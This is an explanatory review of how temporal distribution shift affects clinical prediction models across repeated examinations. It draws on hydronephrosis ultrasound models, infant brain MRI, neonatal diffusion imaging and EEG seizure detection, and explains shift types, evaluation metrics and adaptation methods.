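# Temporal Distribution Shift in Clinical Prediction from Repeated Examinations

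## What changes between a patient's first and later examinations

In clinical prediction, temporal distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. Calendar-time shift comes from changes in hospitals, which buy new equipment and revise their coding and practice over the years. Patient-time shift comes from changes in patients during their care, as they grow and as their disease advances, resolves or responds to treatment. This second kind matters wherever doctors examine the same person many times, because a model that learned mostly from early examinations may miss disease at later ones.

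*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists distribution shift first among the short-term safety problems for medical AI. A model can keep making confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar cases, where a doctor tends to become cautious. In the paper's example, a model that predicted acute kidney injury raised more and more false alarms as the condition became rarer over calendar time.

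### An infant with a swollen kidney

Patient-time shift is easiest to see in a single condition with a long follow-up. One such condition is hydronephrosis, the swelling of one or both kidneys because urine drains poorly. Ultrasound during pregnancy now finds most cases. *Antenatal Hydronephrosis (ANH)* (British Association for Paediatric Nephrology, 2025) estimates that it occurs in about 1 in 100 pregnancies, while *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (Erdman, Rickard and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of up to 5%. The leading pathological cause is an obstruction at the junction of the renal pelvis, which collects urine inside the kidney, and the ureter, which carries it to the bladder. Surgeons can repair this junction with an operation called pyeloplasty.

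More than 80% of infants with hydronephrosis never need an operation, according to *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to identify these infants because no single test reliably separates an obstructed kidney from an unobstructed one (European Association of Urology, *Dilatation of the upper urinary tract (PUJ obstruction)*).

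So doctors watch and wait, usually with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, according to *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022). Some children also have a diuretic renogram, a test of drainage that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. Swelling may take more than three years to go away by itself. The European Association of Urology tells surgeons to base their decision on serial investigations done with the same technique at the same institution. One of its grounds for operating is a fall of more than ten percentage points in the affected kidney's share of total kidney function, which takes at least two examinations to detect.

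A group at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a neural network to spare some infants the invasive tests. It takes two ultrasound views of a kidney, one lengthwise and one crosswise, and returns a score for the chance that the child will eventually need surgery. It is a single-visit model, which predicts from one examination, whether that comes from the first visit or a later one. A multi-visit model combines several examinations of the same patient. In training, the group treated each visit as a separate example and labeled it by whether the child's chart showed that surgeons ever operated (Hua, Rickard and colleagues, 2022, *From Single-Visit to Multi-Visit Image-Based Models*). A child's scans at three weeks and at two years therefore carry the same label, however different they look.

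### Four clocks

So far, "later" has meant a later visit, but time during a child's follow-up can be tracked in at least four ways: by age, time since the first visit, disease stage and calendar date. The invented record below shows how these can differ. The boy was born on 1 March 2022, and nobody noticed his swollen kidney until he was eight months old. The record uses Society for Fetal Urology grades, which run from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe).

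| Date of scan | Age | Time since first visit | Disease stage | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2022 | 8 months | 0 | Grade 3, untreated | Old |
| 1 February 2023 | 11 months | 3 months | Grade 2, untreated | Old |
| 1 August 2023 | 17 months | 9 months | Grade 4, untreated | New |
| 1 November 2023 | 20 months | 12 months | Two months after pyeloplasty | New |
| 1 March 2024 | 24 months | 16 months | Six months after pyeloplasty | New |

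The gap between a patient's age and the time since their first visit is always their age at that visit. For this boy it is eight months. For a girl first scanned between the 15th and 30th day of life, the window that *Swiss Consensus on Prenatal and Early Postnatal Urinary Tract Dilation* (2024) recommends for low-risk infants, it would be about three weeks. Nine months after their first visits, she is not yet ten months old and he is seventeen months. A study that sorts scans by visit number groups theirs together, although his kidney has had seven more months to grow.

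A disease does not progress at a steady pace, and it can reverse. The boy improves, worsens and then has treatment, and real patients also fluctuate. *Appropriate timing of performing abdominal ultrasonography and termination of follow-up observation* followed 181 children with grade 1 or 2 swelling. Among the grade 1 cases, the swelling had gone by twelve months in 47%, while 14.6% moved up a grade. Across both grades, it disappeared and later came back in 40.5%. These were mild cases, and none of those that worsened needed pyeloplasty. Researchers rarely know when a disease truly began, so they commonly count time from diagnosis instead, as *Competing risks models with two time scales* (2025) does for cancer.

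Treatment complicates the stage further, because the swelling remains after the obstruction is gone. EMJ's *Ultrasound Tracks Upper Urinary Tract Remodelling After Pyeloplasty* (September 2026) summarises a study of 31 children in which the diameter of the renal pelvis had fallen by 30% two months after successful surgery and by 60% after six months. The boy's fourth scan would still show a swollen kidney, even though the urine now drains.

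A hospital can also change between a patient's examinations. Between February and August 2023, the boy's hospital replaced its scanner, and over the same six months he grew and his disease worsened. If a model performed poorly on his August scan, it would be impossible to tell from his record alone which of the three changes was responsible. A whole dataset of such records can have the same problem.

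The choice of time scale can change a finding even when the patients stay the same. In *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026) studied whether fewer of 29,607 older German patients with fractures died after their hospital was certified in geriatric trauma care. With calendar time as the scale, certification seemed harmful, because the death rate was 1.13 times as high afterwards. With time since each patient's admission, the ratio was 1.04, which is compatible with no effect. The results differed because the risk of death is highest just after admission, and on any given date the patients from before certification had been in the study longer and were past that period. An analysis that used both time scales gave a ratio of 1.00. Repeated scans pose the same problem. For a screening programme for abdominal aortic aneurysms,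 *Making predictions from complex longitudinal data* reports quite different estimates of average growth depending on whether the analysts counted time from the first screening or from birth.

### What it means for the data to change with time

The idea can be put exactly. Let x stand for the ultrasound images, and let y be 1 if the child eventually has surgery and 0 otherwise. Let t be the reading on one chosen clock. The joint distribution P(x, y | t) then gives the frequency of each combination of picture and outcome among the children who attend at t. If it is the same for every t, there is no shift along that clock. Two ways of splitting it show what can move:

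P(x, y | t) = P(x | t) × P(y | x, t)

P(x, y | t) = P(y | t) × P(x | y, t)

Suppose first that only the inputs change, so P(x | t) changes but P(y | x) does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes it as a new input distribution with a stable predictive mechanism. For example, older children have larger kidneys, but any given image still implies the same chance of surgery. A model may still work after such a shift. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) trained models on 90,000 members of the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict who smoked. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on older people. But a flexible model beat a simple linear one with or without the shift, since it could fit the relation between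 signs and outcome over a wider range.

That defence needs training data from the whole range. The Toronto group's first training set, which Kwong and colleagues break down by age, had 60 observations of kidneys in children over five, and none of those kidneys was operated on. A model could not learn directly from these data how an obstructed kidney looks at that age.

The share of positives, P(y | t), can also change between visits while P(x | y) stays the same. In the same training set, 69 of the 472 kidneys seen at a first ultrasound (14.6%) went to surgery, compared with 8 of 120 (6.7%) at the fifth. A kidney's label does not change between visits, so the fall must come from which children were still attending. This selective loss from follow-up is a separate problem. In the group's next dataset, the share changed little, from 27% at the first ultrasound to 24% at the fifth, though the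 fifth-visit figure is based on only 21 kidneys.

When the share of kidneys that go to surgery changes, the same ultrasound image implies a different chance of surgery, even if diseased and healthy kidneys look exactly as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of surgery after seeing an image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more common that image is among kidneys that go to surgery than among those that don't. With the counts above, an image that is ten times more common implies a 63% chance of surgery at the first ultrasound and a 42% chance at the fifth. Someone who knows the new share can use the same rule to correct the model's probabilities without retraining it.

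The hardest case is a change in P(y | x, t), the relationship between the findings and the outcome, because the signs of disease have changed. A wide renal pelvis is a warning sign in an untreated infant, but the same width may be a normal stage of recovery two months after pyeloplasty. Knowing how many children need surgery does not correct the model's predictions from that width.

How much any of this hurts depends also on the mix of times in the training data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a set of tests for shift between calendar years, write the training distribution as a weighted sum, and the formula holds for any clock:

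P_train(x, y) = Σ λ(t) × P(x, y | t), summed over all t

Each weight λ(t) is the fraction of training examples that come from time t. In the Toronto training set, the first two ultrasounds supplied 838 of the 1,643 observations, just over half, while the sixth and later ones supplied 223. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all these examples, so a model can do well on average and still predict poorly at times with small weights.

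### Five kinds of shift in medical images

These formulas don't distinguish the image from the patient's anatomy. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) adds a third variable, Z, for the true anatomy, of which the image X is an imperfect measurement. This makes it possible to separate changes in the anatomy from changes in how it is imaged. The paper names five types of shift, all of which can arise during the follow-up of hydronephrosis.

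| Type | What changes | Example from follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Population shift | P(Z), the anatomy of the people examined | Kidneys are larger at three years than at three weeks, with or without disease |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), the share with the outcome | 14.6% of kidneys at the first ultrasound go to surgery, 6.7% at the fifth |
| Manifestation shift | P(Z \| Y), how the condition shows in the body | After successful surgery an unobstructed kidney stays swollen for months |
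| Acquisition shift | P(X \| Z), how the machine renders the body | The hospital replaces its scanner between two visits |
| Annotation shift | P(Y \| X), how people label the same image | Surgeons adopt a new guideline and operate on kidneys they would once have watched |

The first row is maturation, meaning normal growth that changes measurements whether or not disease is present. The change in the last row could happen in Britain, where the British Association for Paediatric Nephrology is planning a national guideline because practice varies between centres. Differences between hospitals suggest how much labels can change. In the data of Khondker and colleagues, surgeons performed pyeloplasty on 12% of patients in a Toronto cohort, 5% at Stanford and 67% in Philadelphia. The researchers suspect that the hospitals differed both in their indications for surgery and in which patients entered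 the data.

Castro and colleagues link most of these types to the direction of causation between image and label. If the disease causes what the image shows, as a tumour causes a skin lesion's appearance, they call prediction anticausal, and prevalence and manifestation shift apply. If a person assigns the label by looking at the image, they call prediction causal, and population and annotation shift apply. Hydronephrosis doesn't fit neatly into either case. Obstruction affects how the kidney looks in the image, but the label is the decision to operate, which surgeons base partly on such images, so it is reasonable to consider all five types.

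The types also differ in whether they can be corrected. Bayes' rule can correct for a known shift in prevalence, but according to Castro and colleagues, manifestation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions about how the signs have changed. One type is also easily mistaken for another. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics can move a model's scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence, so a drift in the scores is not enough to identify its cause.

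### Measuring what a model misses

Whether a shift harms patients depends on the errors it causes. A clinical prediction model gives each patient a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Suppose 200 infants have a scan and 30 of them later need surgery.

| | Later needed surgery | Never needed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 27 | 51 |
| Model did not flag | 3 | 119 |

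Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 119 of 170, or 70%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Kwong and colleagues chose their threshold to reach 90% sensitivity on validation data because they judged a missed obstruction especially harmful. In their first test, on a random fifth of the original data, the model had 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity.

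Each of these two measures is calculated from a single column of the table, so a change in the share of positives does not in itself alter them. Many other measures do change. If only 10 of 200 children at a later visit need surgery, and sensitivity and specificity are still 90% and 70%, the model flags 9 children correctly and 57 wrongly. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, drops from 0.50 to 0.24, although the model has become no worse at recognising either group. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns of this effect for F1 and plain accuracy, two of the measures imaging researchers use most.

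The studies of hydronephrosis rely on another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table's 30 positives and 170 negatives form 5,100 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the model orders 4,590 of them correctly. The calculation uses no threshold, which makes models easier to compare but hides one kind of failure. If every score at later visits dropped by the same amount, the AUROC at those visits would not change, while sick children's scores fell below a threshold that the developers had set on earlier data.

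### Three answers

Published studies support three different answers to the question of how much a patient's own course matters to such a model.

On one reading, later examinations produce different data because growth changes the anatomy, and disease stage and treatment change what its appearance means. On this reading, a model trained mainly on early scans will miss cases among older or treated children. The European Association of Urology's insistence on the time course of the swelling fits this view, though a surgeon may need different information to make a decision than a network needs to make a prediction.

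Another interpretation is that a single examination from any visit is enough. Khondker and colleagues found no significant difference between predictions from a child's first ultrasound and those from the latest, and no significant gain from combining several. *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology* (2026) concludes that more longitudinal information is not automatically better.

The remaining answer is that models do fail on later data, but for other reasons. Kwong and colleagues' model failed badly in a silent trial, a test on new patients in real time with its output hidden from their clinicians. They first suspected the children's ages, among other things, then recovered most of the lost performance by changing how they prepared the image files. The same Toronto group supplied much of the evidence that a single scan is enough, so those two answers rest partly on the same patients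 and the same network.

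## The case that growth makes later examinations a different kind of data

Growth alone can make a prediction model fail, even if the patient stays healthy and the hospital changes nothing. A network learns what each sign indicates from patients of certain ages, and it applies the same rule after normal development has altered the sign. Often this adds only a few errors, but some signs come to indicate the opposite of what they did before, and a network that depends on them can be confidently wrong about most of a scan. Such a reversal occurs in brain MRI of every healthy infant within about a year of birth.

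### How grey and white matter swap brightness

Researchers who study early brain development rely on segmentation, in which software labels each voxel (a tiny cube of the scan) as grey matter, white matter or fluid. Grey matter contains the bodies of nerve cells and includes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. White matter contains the fibres that connect those cells. On a T1-weighted scan, a standard type of MRI, white matter is brighter than grey matter in adults but darker in newborns.

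The main cause is myelin, a fatty sheath that forms around nerve fibres as the brain matures. As myelin builds up, white matter brightens on T1-weighted scans. Dibble, Savardi and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation*, divide the change into three phases. Until about five months, grey matter is brighter than white matter. Between six and nine months, the two overlap in brightness, which researchers call the isointense phase. After nine months, white matter is brighter, as in adults.

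Other groups draw the boundaries slightly differently. Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca (2025), in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, put the low-contrast period at six to eight months, while Henschel, Kügler and colleagues (2023), in *VINNA for Neonates*, place the reversal at around five to nine months. Contrast also reverses at different times in different parts of the same brain. In one example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a four-month-old's cortex was bright at the front of the head and dark at the back, so a program that relied on brightness would need two opposite rules for the same scan. T2-weighted scans, another standard type, change in the opposite direction. The brain also doubles in volume over the first two years.

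### What the reversal does to a network

Suppose a simple program learned from newborn scans that any brain tissue brighter than 50 is grey matter. The brightness values below are invented.

| Age | Grey matter | White matter | Result of the newborn rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 60 | 40 | Both tissues correct |
| 7 months | 55 | 55 | All tissue labelled grey |
| 18 months | 45 | 70 | Both tissues wrong |

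If x is brightness and y is tissue type, then P(y | x, t) has changed with age, which is the hardest kind of shift to correct.

Brightness varies within each tissue, so the AUROC gives a fuller picture than a single cut-off. Suppose that in newborns a random grey voxel is brighter than a random white one 90% of the time. Brightness, used as a score for grey matter, then has an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC falls to 0.50 when the two tissues cover the same range of brightness, and to 0.10 once they have fully swapped. An AUROC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing, but the scan still contains the information, because reversing the score would restore the AUROC to 0.90. Reversing the score would not help when the AUROC is 0.50.

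The two ages present different problems. Training on scans of toddlers would fix the failure in toddlers, but no amount of training on scans of seven-month-olds would let a network separate their tissues by T1 brightness alone. According to Henschel and colleagues, developers working on that phase mostly combine T1-weighted with T2-weighted scans.

Real networks also use shape and position, so they should fail less completely than the simple rule, but they do still fail. Henschel and colleagues write that networks for newborns and networks for the isointense phase cannot easily replace each other, though they cite no experiment that swapped them. Dibble and colleagues planned to compare their own software with several widely used tools for adult brains, but dropped three because they did so poorly on infants in a first check. Hoffmann and colleagues tested two recent programs designed for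 infants. Both substantially mislabelled the brains of severely preterm babies scanned at 26 weeks after the mother's last period, and one marked out too little of the brain of a child aged 4.7 years. The error in the older child probably arose because the brain was larger than the template to which the program aligned it, so growth can cause errors without any change in contrast.

The same two papers contain the best evidence that such failures can be avoided. Dibble and colleagues kept two programs in their comparison that were not designed for infants, because both gave satisfactory results. Their own network has two levels. The lower level learned the coarse layout of the brain from 1,049 adult scans, and the researchers then froze it and trained the upper level on 677 infant scans. On 30 scans from other sites, this network was more robust than the same network trained only on infants.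 Much of what a network learns from adults, such as where each structure lies, evidently holds at birth. The reference labels came from other software and contain errors, so the comparison measures agreement with that software more directly than anatomical accuracy.

Hoffmann and colleagues went further and deliberately made brightness unreliable. They generated many of their training images from maps of the brain's structures, giving each structure a random shade, so the cortex might be black in one image and white in the next. A network trained this way has to find the cortex by its shape and surroundings. The researchers trained the network on newborns and infants up to nine months old, then tested it on 15 children aged up to five years. Accuracy remained high, although some of these children were as much as four years older than anyone in the training data.

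The damage therefore depends on whether growth alters the features a network relies on. If it does, a gap in age between the training data and later examinations can severely degrade the network's predictions; otherwise, the same gap may do little harm. Anyone who argues that growth will make a particular model fail needs to show that the model relies on something growth changes.

### Seven weeks of growth on one scanner

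The programs in those comparisons differed in design as well as in the ages they trained on. Researchers can remove the difference in design by training the same network separately on two age groups, then testing each version on patients from the other group. In *Deep Learning for fODF Estimation in Infant Brains*, Lin, Kebiri and colleagues (2025) did this with newborns.

Their networks estimated the directions of nerve fibres from diffusion MRI rather than predicting disease. Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it, so measurements in many directions show which way the fibres run and whether two bundles cross in the same voxel. A full scan of a newborn in this study took 300 measurements, which required the baby to lie still for a long time. The researchers wanted networks that could produce the same estimates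 from 6 to 45 measurements.

The newborns came from the Developing Human Connectome Project, a British study that used a single scanner. The early group had 105 babies scanned at 33 to 38 weeks of postmenstrual age, and the late group had 105 scanned at 41 to 45 weeks. Their median ages were seven weeks apart. Postmenstrual age is counted from the mother's last period before the pregnancy, so a birth at term falls at about 40 weeks. In each group, the researchers used scans from 50 babies for training and validation and from 55 for testing. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of network, which differed in how much of the image they used at a time: a single voxel, a block three voxels wide, or, for a U-Net (a common design for medical images), a block 16 voxels wide.

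Networks did best when they trained and tested on the same age group. Those trained on younger babies and tested on older ones lost substantial accuracy, especially where two bundles of fibres crossed. Those trained on older babies and tested on younger ones lost little, and the difference between the two directions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Seven weeks of growth thus had a measurable effect even though the scanner and protocol stayed the same.

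The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper shows the losses mainly in graphs. An earlier study by the same group, *Ground-truth effects in learning-based fiber orientation distribution estimation in neonatal brains* (Lin, Kebiri and colleagues, 2024), gives some figures. It used almost the same age ranges, with 65 babies in each group, 15 of them for testing. It reports an agreement rate for voxels with two bundles, which is the number of voxels where the network and the reference both show two bundles, divided by the number where at least one does. If the reference shows two bundles in 300 voxels and the network in 200, with 100 in common, the rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

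With one standard method of computing the reference, a network trained at the right age reached an agreement rate of about 28% on early babies, and one trained on late babies reached only 18%. With a second method, the rates were 55% and 50%. Training at the wrong age therefore reduced agreement by more than a third under the first method and by about a tenth under the second, in the same babies.

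Growth may not explain the whole loss, because some of the apparent shift may lie in the reference answers. Researchers cannot directly check the fibres in a living baby's brain, so they calculate these answers from the full scan. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that the two methods of calculation agreed on only 13.5% of the voxels where either found two bundles. The first method separates grey from white matter by how their signals differ, and that difference is smaller in newborns and changes with age. A similar doubt applies to any clinical model whose labels come from doctors, if doctors judge a three-year-old by different standards than a three-week-old.

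### Which direction loses more

Training on the younger group was the worse choice in the 2025 study, but the research group's own results don't support a general rule that developers should train on older patients.

Lin, Gholipour and colleagues (2023) ran a first version of the experiment on newborns from the same project in *Cross-Age and Cross-Site Domain Shift Impacts*. They found the larger loss when training on older newborns and testing on younger ones, but their younger group was much less mature, at 27 to 35 weeks, and each test set had only ten babies. The 2025 paper describes the loss in this direction as minimal, although the 2024 study also found one, a drop from 28% to 18%. The 2025 result deserves more weight because it rests on more babies and three networks, but it comes from two particular age ranges.

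In 2025, Lin and colleagues also exchanged networks between newborns and 165 older babies, aged 2 to 24 months, from an American study called the Baby Connectome Project. On two measures, networks trained on the older babies and tested on newborns did worse than those exchanged the other way. The first measure, the angular correlation coefficient, compares predicted and reference fibres and is 1 when the two have exactly the same shape. With six input directions, networks trained on newborns scored 0.77 to 0.83 on older babies, while networks trained on older babies scored 0.74 to 0.79 on newborns. The second measure describes how strongly the fibres in a voxel share one direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained on older babies made large errors on this measure in newborns, averaging 0.20 to 0.25 for two of the designs and 0.40 to 0.45 for the third.

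Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rapid changes in the brain around birth, which scans of older babies do not show. That is plausible, but equipment changed along with age, since the newborns were scanned in a Philips scanner and the older babies in a Siemens one, with different protocols. The researchers note that the losses between the two datasets were much larger than those between early and late newborns, and that the larger losses reflect both age and equipment.

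The older babies do allow one comparison without a change of scanner. In 2023, Lin and colleagues trained networks on babies from the American study aged up to 11 months and tested them on children aged 20 to 36 months, then did the reverse. Performance was more stable than it had been among the newborns, even though the age gap was many months instead of a few weeks. They also found that a standard measure of how directional the white matter is rose steeply among newborns and levelled off among the older babies. Performance therefore fell more at ages when the tissue was changing quickly, as one would expect if growth were the cause.

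It also means no single age marks the point where a child's data become different, because the same child can be stable on one kind of scan while changing fast on another. The younger group in that comparison included the first year, when T1 contrast reverses, but the fibre networks were hardly affected.

### Adapting with one to ten infants

How much a mismatch matters depends partly on how easily developers can repair it. Lin and colleagues tried two methods for transferring networks between newborns and babies, using data from 1, 2, 5 or 10 infants in the new dataset.

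The first, the Method of Moments, changes the scans without changing the network. It replaces each signal S with αS + β, where α and β bring the average and spread of the new scans close to those of the training scans, and it needs no reference answers. The second, fine-tuning, briefly continues training the network on data from the new infants. This requires reference answers, and therefore a full-length scan of each of those infants.

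The Method of Moments gave a significant improvement in 325 of 336 combinations of network, measure, input size, number of infants and direction of transfer, and fine-tuning did so in 324. Fine-tuning generally worked better, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of infants. Five infants were enough for satisfactory results in most cases.

Fine-tuning the networks from babies to newborns improved their results significantly. The angular correlation rose from 0.74–0.79 to 0.78–0.88. The error on the directional measure fell from 0.40–0.45 to 0.15–0.20 for the worst design and from 0.20–0.25 to 0.08–0.15 for the U-Net, but these errors were still larger than in the opposite direction. Adding infants made little difference to the agreement rate in newborns until there were ten.

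The 2025 experiments adapted networks to a new age and a new scanner at once, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from adjusting for growth. In a small test of age alone, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks on five newborns from the other age group, on the same scanner, and errors fell consistently. To check whether the new infants' data alone explained the improvement, they also trained a network from scratch on ten infants from the new dataset. It did notably worse than an adapted network, so most of what the original network had learned was still useful at the new age.

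### Seizures in children and adults

Like brain scans, electroencephalography (EEG) recordings change with age. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and doctors use it to find seizures, many of which have no outward signs. Unlike estimating fibres, detecting seizures is a diagnostic task, and researchers have measured performance on it with the AUROC.

In the best-known comparison of children and adults, *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained one network on recordings from a children's hospital at Stanford and another on recordings from the adult hospital. The recordings came from more than 12,000 patients, and the training labels were rough notes that staff had made during routine monitoring. For testing, a specialist labelled about 240 clips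 from each hospital. The researchers ran the experiment with 12-second clips and again with 60-second clips.

| Clip length | Trained on children, tested on adults | Trained on adults, tested on children |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 26 points lower | 4 points lower |
| 60 seconds | 7 points lower | 14 points lower |

The figures are changes in AUROC, in hundredths. A loss of 26 points is enough to turn a good detector into a poor one. With longer clips, the loss between the same two groups of patients was only 7 points, and the direction of transfer with the larger loss also changed. The effect of age therefore depended heavily on the task setup. Short clips were a problem in adults even without a change of age group. When each network was tested on patients from its own hospital, the adult network reached an AUROC of 0.82 with 12-second clips, against 0.91 for the children's network. With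 60-second clips, the scores were 0.94 and 0.93. The researchers suggest that the gap at 12 seconds may be partly because adults more often have seizures that begin in one part of the brain and develop slowly, while children more often have seizures that involve the whole brain at once, which are easier to recognise in a short clip.

They also mention that children have smaller heads and that the two hospitals had different mixtures of staff writing the notes. Differences between hospitals could also affect the transfer results, because a change of hospital can lower performance as much as a change of age. When Saab and colleagues tested a network trained on a public dataset from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia on Stanford's patients, it scored 24 points below Stanford's own network. Part of that gap arose because the Philadelphia dataset was much smaller. Still, the transfer results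 can't show how much of the 26 points came from age.

Newer tests are smaller and their results are milder. *Evolved Spiking Neural Networks for EEG Seizure Detection* (2026) trained two types of network on recordings from a children's hospital in Boston and tested them, without retraining, on 14 patients from Siena, Italy. *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning* (2025) identifies the Siena dataset as adult. The networks had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.42 and 0.47 on the Siena patients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Both scores were lower than on the Boston recordings.

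A second comparison in the study gives reason to doubt that this drop is a failure to transfer from children to adults. On two subsets of the Siena patients, the Boston networks did about as well as networks trained on other Siena patients, or better. The lower score probably means that the Siena recordings are harder, or that there were too few Siena patients to learn from. The Boston networks also scored 0.26 to 0.34 on one subset and 0.53 to 0.56 on the other, so with this few patients the choice of test patients can matter more than their age. *PySeizure* (2025) reports comparable accuracy for several simpler classifiers moved between the Boston dataset and the one from Temple University Hospital.

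### Preterm and term

The fibre studies found the fastest change before and around birth, when EEG also changes quickly. *Rhythmic EEG patterns in extremely preterm infants* points out that recordings from babies born extremely early contain rhythmic patterns that a detector may flag, although not all of them meet the definition of a seizure. By that definition, a seizure lasts at least ten seconds, has a clear beginning, middle and end, and evolves. A detector not trained on such young babies would probably cause harm more through false alarms, which lower specificity, than through missed seizures.

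The closest thing to a direct test comes from animals. In *Deep Learning for Generalized EEG Seizure Detection after Hypoxia–Ischemia*, Abbasi, Davidson and colleagues (2024) recorded seizures in 40 fetal sheep, most of which had been deprived of oxygen or blood flow to the brain. Fourteen were preterm, with brains about as mature as a human baby's at 28 to 30 weeks, and the rest were near term. Some of the near-term sheep were also cooled, which is a treatment for newborns with this kind of injury. The researchers held out one group at a time and trained a seizure detector on the others.

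Detectors trained only on near-term animals reached an AUROC of 0.992 on preterm ones. When the training data included preterm animals, the AUROC was 0.965 on uncooled near-term animals and 0.896 on cooled ones. With all groups mixed in training, it was 0.994. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that seizures at term contain a wider range of frequencies, which includes those of preterm seizures, so a detector trained on term seizures can also detect preterm ones.

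That explanation could account for asymmetries elsewhere, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The detectors tested on uncooled near-term animals had also trained on cooled near-term ones, so none had trained only on preterm animals. The cause of injury also differed: the researchers blocked the umbilical cord in preterm animals and the neck arteries in the others. The lowest score involved a treatment, which can change the data independently of growth. The electrodes lay directly on the membrane around the brain, where the signal is much cleaner than on a baby's scalp. Even so, the loss between the two uncooled groups was under three points, and mixing the ages in training removed it.

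### From different people to one growing child

In all of these experiments, models were trained on one set of individuals and tested on another. But a doctor who follows a child wants to know whether a model that works for this child today will still work in two years.

The difference is easy to write down. Suppose researchers examine group A at a younger age a, and group B at an older age b, and compare the average of some measurement. The gap between them has two parts:

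mean_B(b) − mean_A(a) = [mean_B(b) − mean_B(a)] + [mean_B(a) − mean_A(a)]

The first bracket is how much group B changed as it grew, and the second is how much the two groups would have differed at the same age. A study that examines each person once measures only their sum.

In the newborn studies, the second bracket is unlikely to be zero. A baby scanned at 35 weeks of postmenstrual age must already have been born by then. The median age in the early group of 2025 was 35.6 weeks, so at least half of those babies were preterm (born before 37 weeks). The late group could include babies born at term. The experiment therefore compared younger brains with older ones, and also babies born early with babies who may have spent several more weeks in the womb. For Stanford's children and adults, the second bracket contains every difference between the patients of one hospital and those of another,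 including the kinds of epilepsy that bring people to each.

The reversal of T1 contrast is an exception because every child must go through it. Grey matter is brighter than white matter in healthy newborns and darker in healthy adults, so the reversal isn't just an average difference that might come from the choice of patients. Only its timing is uncertain. The sources date it differently, which suggests that age in months is an imperfect guide to the state of a particular infant's brain.

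To measure gradual changes, researchers need repeated examinations of the same person. *EEG Maturational Age Estimation* (Pavlidis, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) used three separate hours of EEG from each of 29 healthy preterm newborns, all from the first three days after birth. Two neurologists judged how mature each recording looked, without knowing which recordings came from the same baby or exactly how old the baby was. In a statistical model that gave each newborn a separate baseline, each additional day of life raised one neurologist's estimate by 6.6 days and the other's by 3.7. At those rates, a recording from the third day would look one to two weeks more mature than one from the first.

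So an individual's data can change faster than one would expect from the elapsed time. But the margins of error are wide, at 3.5 to 9.2 days for the first neurologist and 0.5 to 6.9 for the second. A change this fast probably reflects the baby's adjustment to life outside the womb as well as ordinary growth. A baby born at 28 weeks and examined on the third day may therefore differ from one born at 28 weeks and two days and examined at once, though both have the same postmenstrual age. The study measured experts' opinions and did not test whether a seizure detector made more mistakes on the third day than on the first.

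Hydronephrosis probably resembles these gradual changes more than the reversal in the brain. Urine looks black on ultrasound at any age, so the main sign of a swollen kidney does not reverse as a healthy child grows. The kidney gets larger and its proportions change, which may make a model somewhat less accurate, but the size of that loss can't be predicted from the brain studies.

A direct test would track a model's errors in the same children as they grow. The fibre studies instead compared separate age groups. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that some babies in the Developing Human Connectome Project had more than one scanning session, so data for such a test already exist for newborns' brains.

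## The case that disease stage and treatment change the signs a model relies on

Disease can alter the data as growth does, and doctors knew of this problem long before neural networks. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein examined why so many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One of the two main causes they found was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients. Epidemiologists now use the term "spectrum effect" for variation in a test's accuracy between groups of patients, including groups at different stages of the same disease.

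A well-known example is the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe an early study in which 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer had raised levels, while healthy people had much lower ones. The test therefore looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. When later studies included people with less advanced cancer and people with other bowel diseases, the test was much less accurate, and doctors stopped using it to find new cancers.

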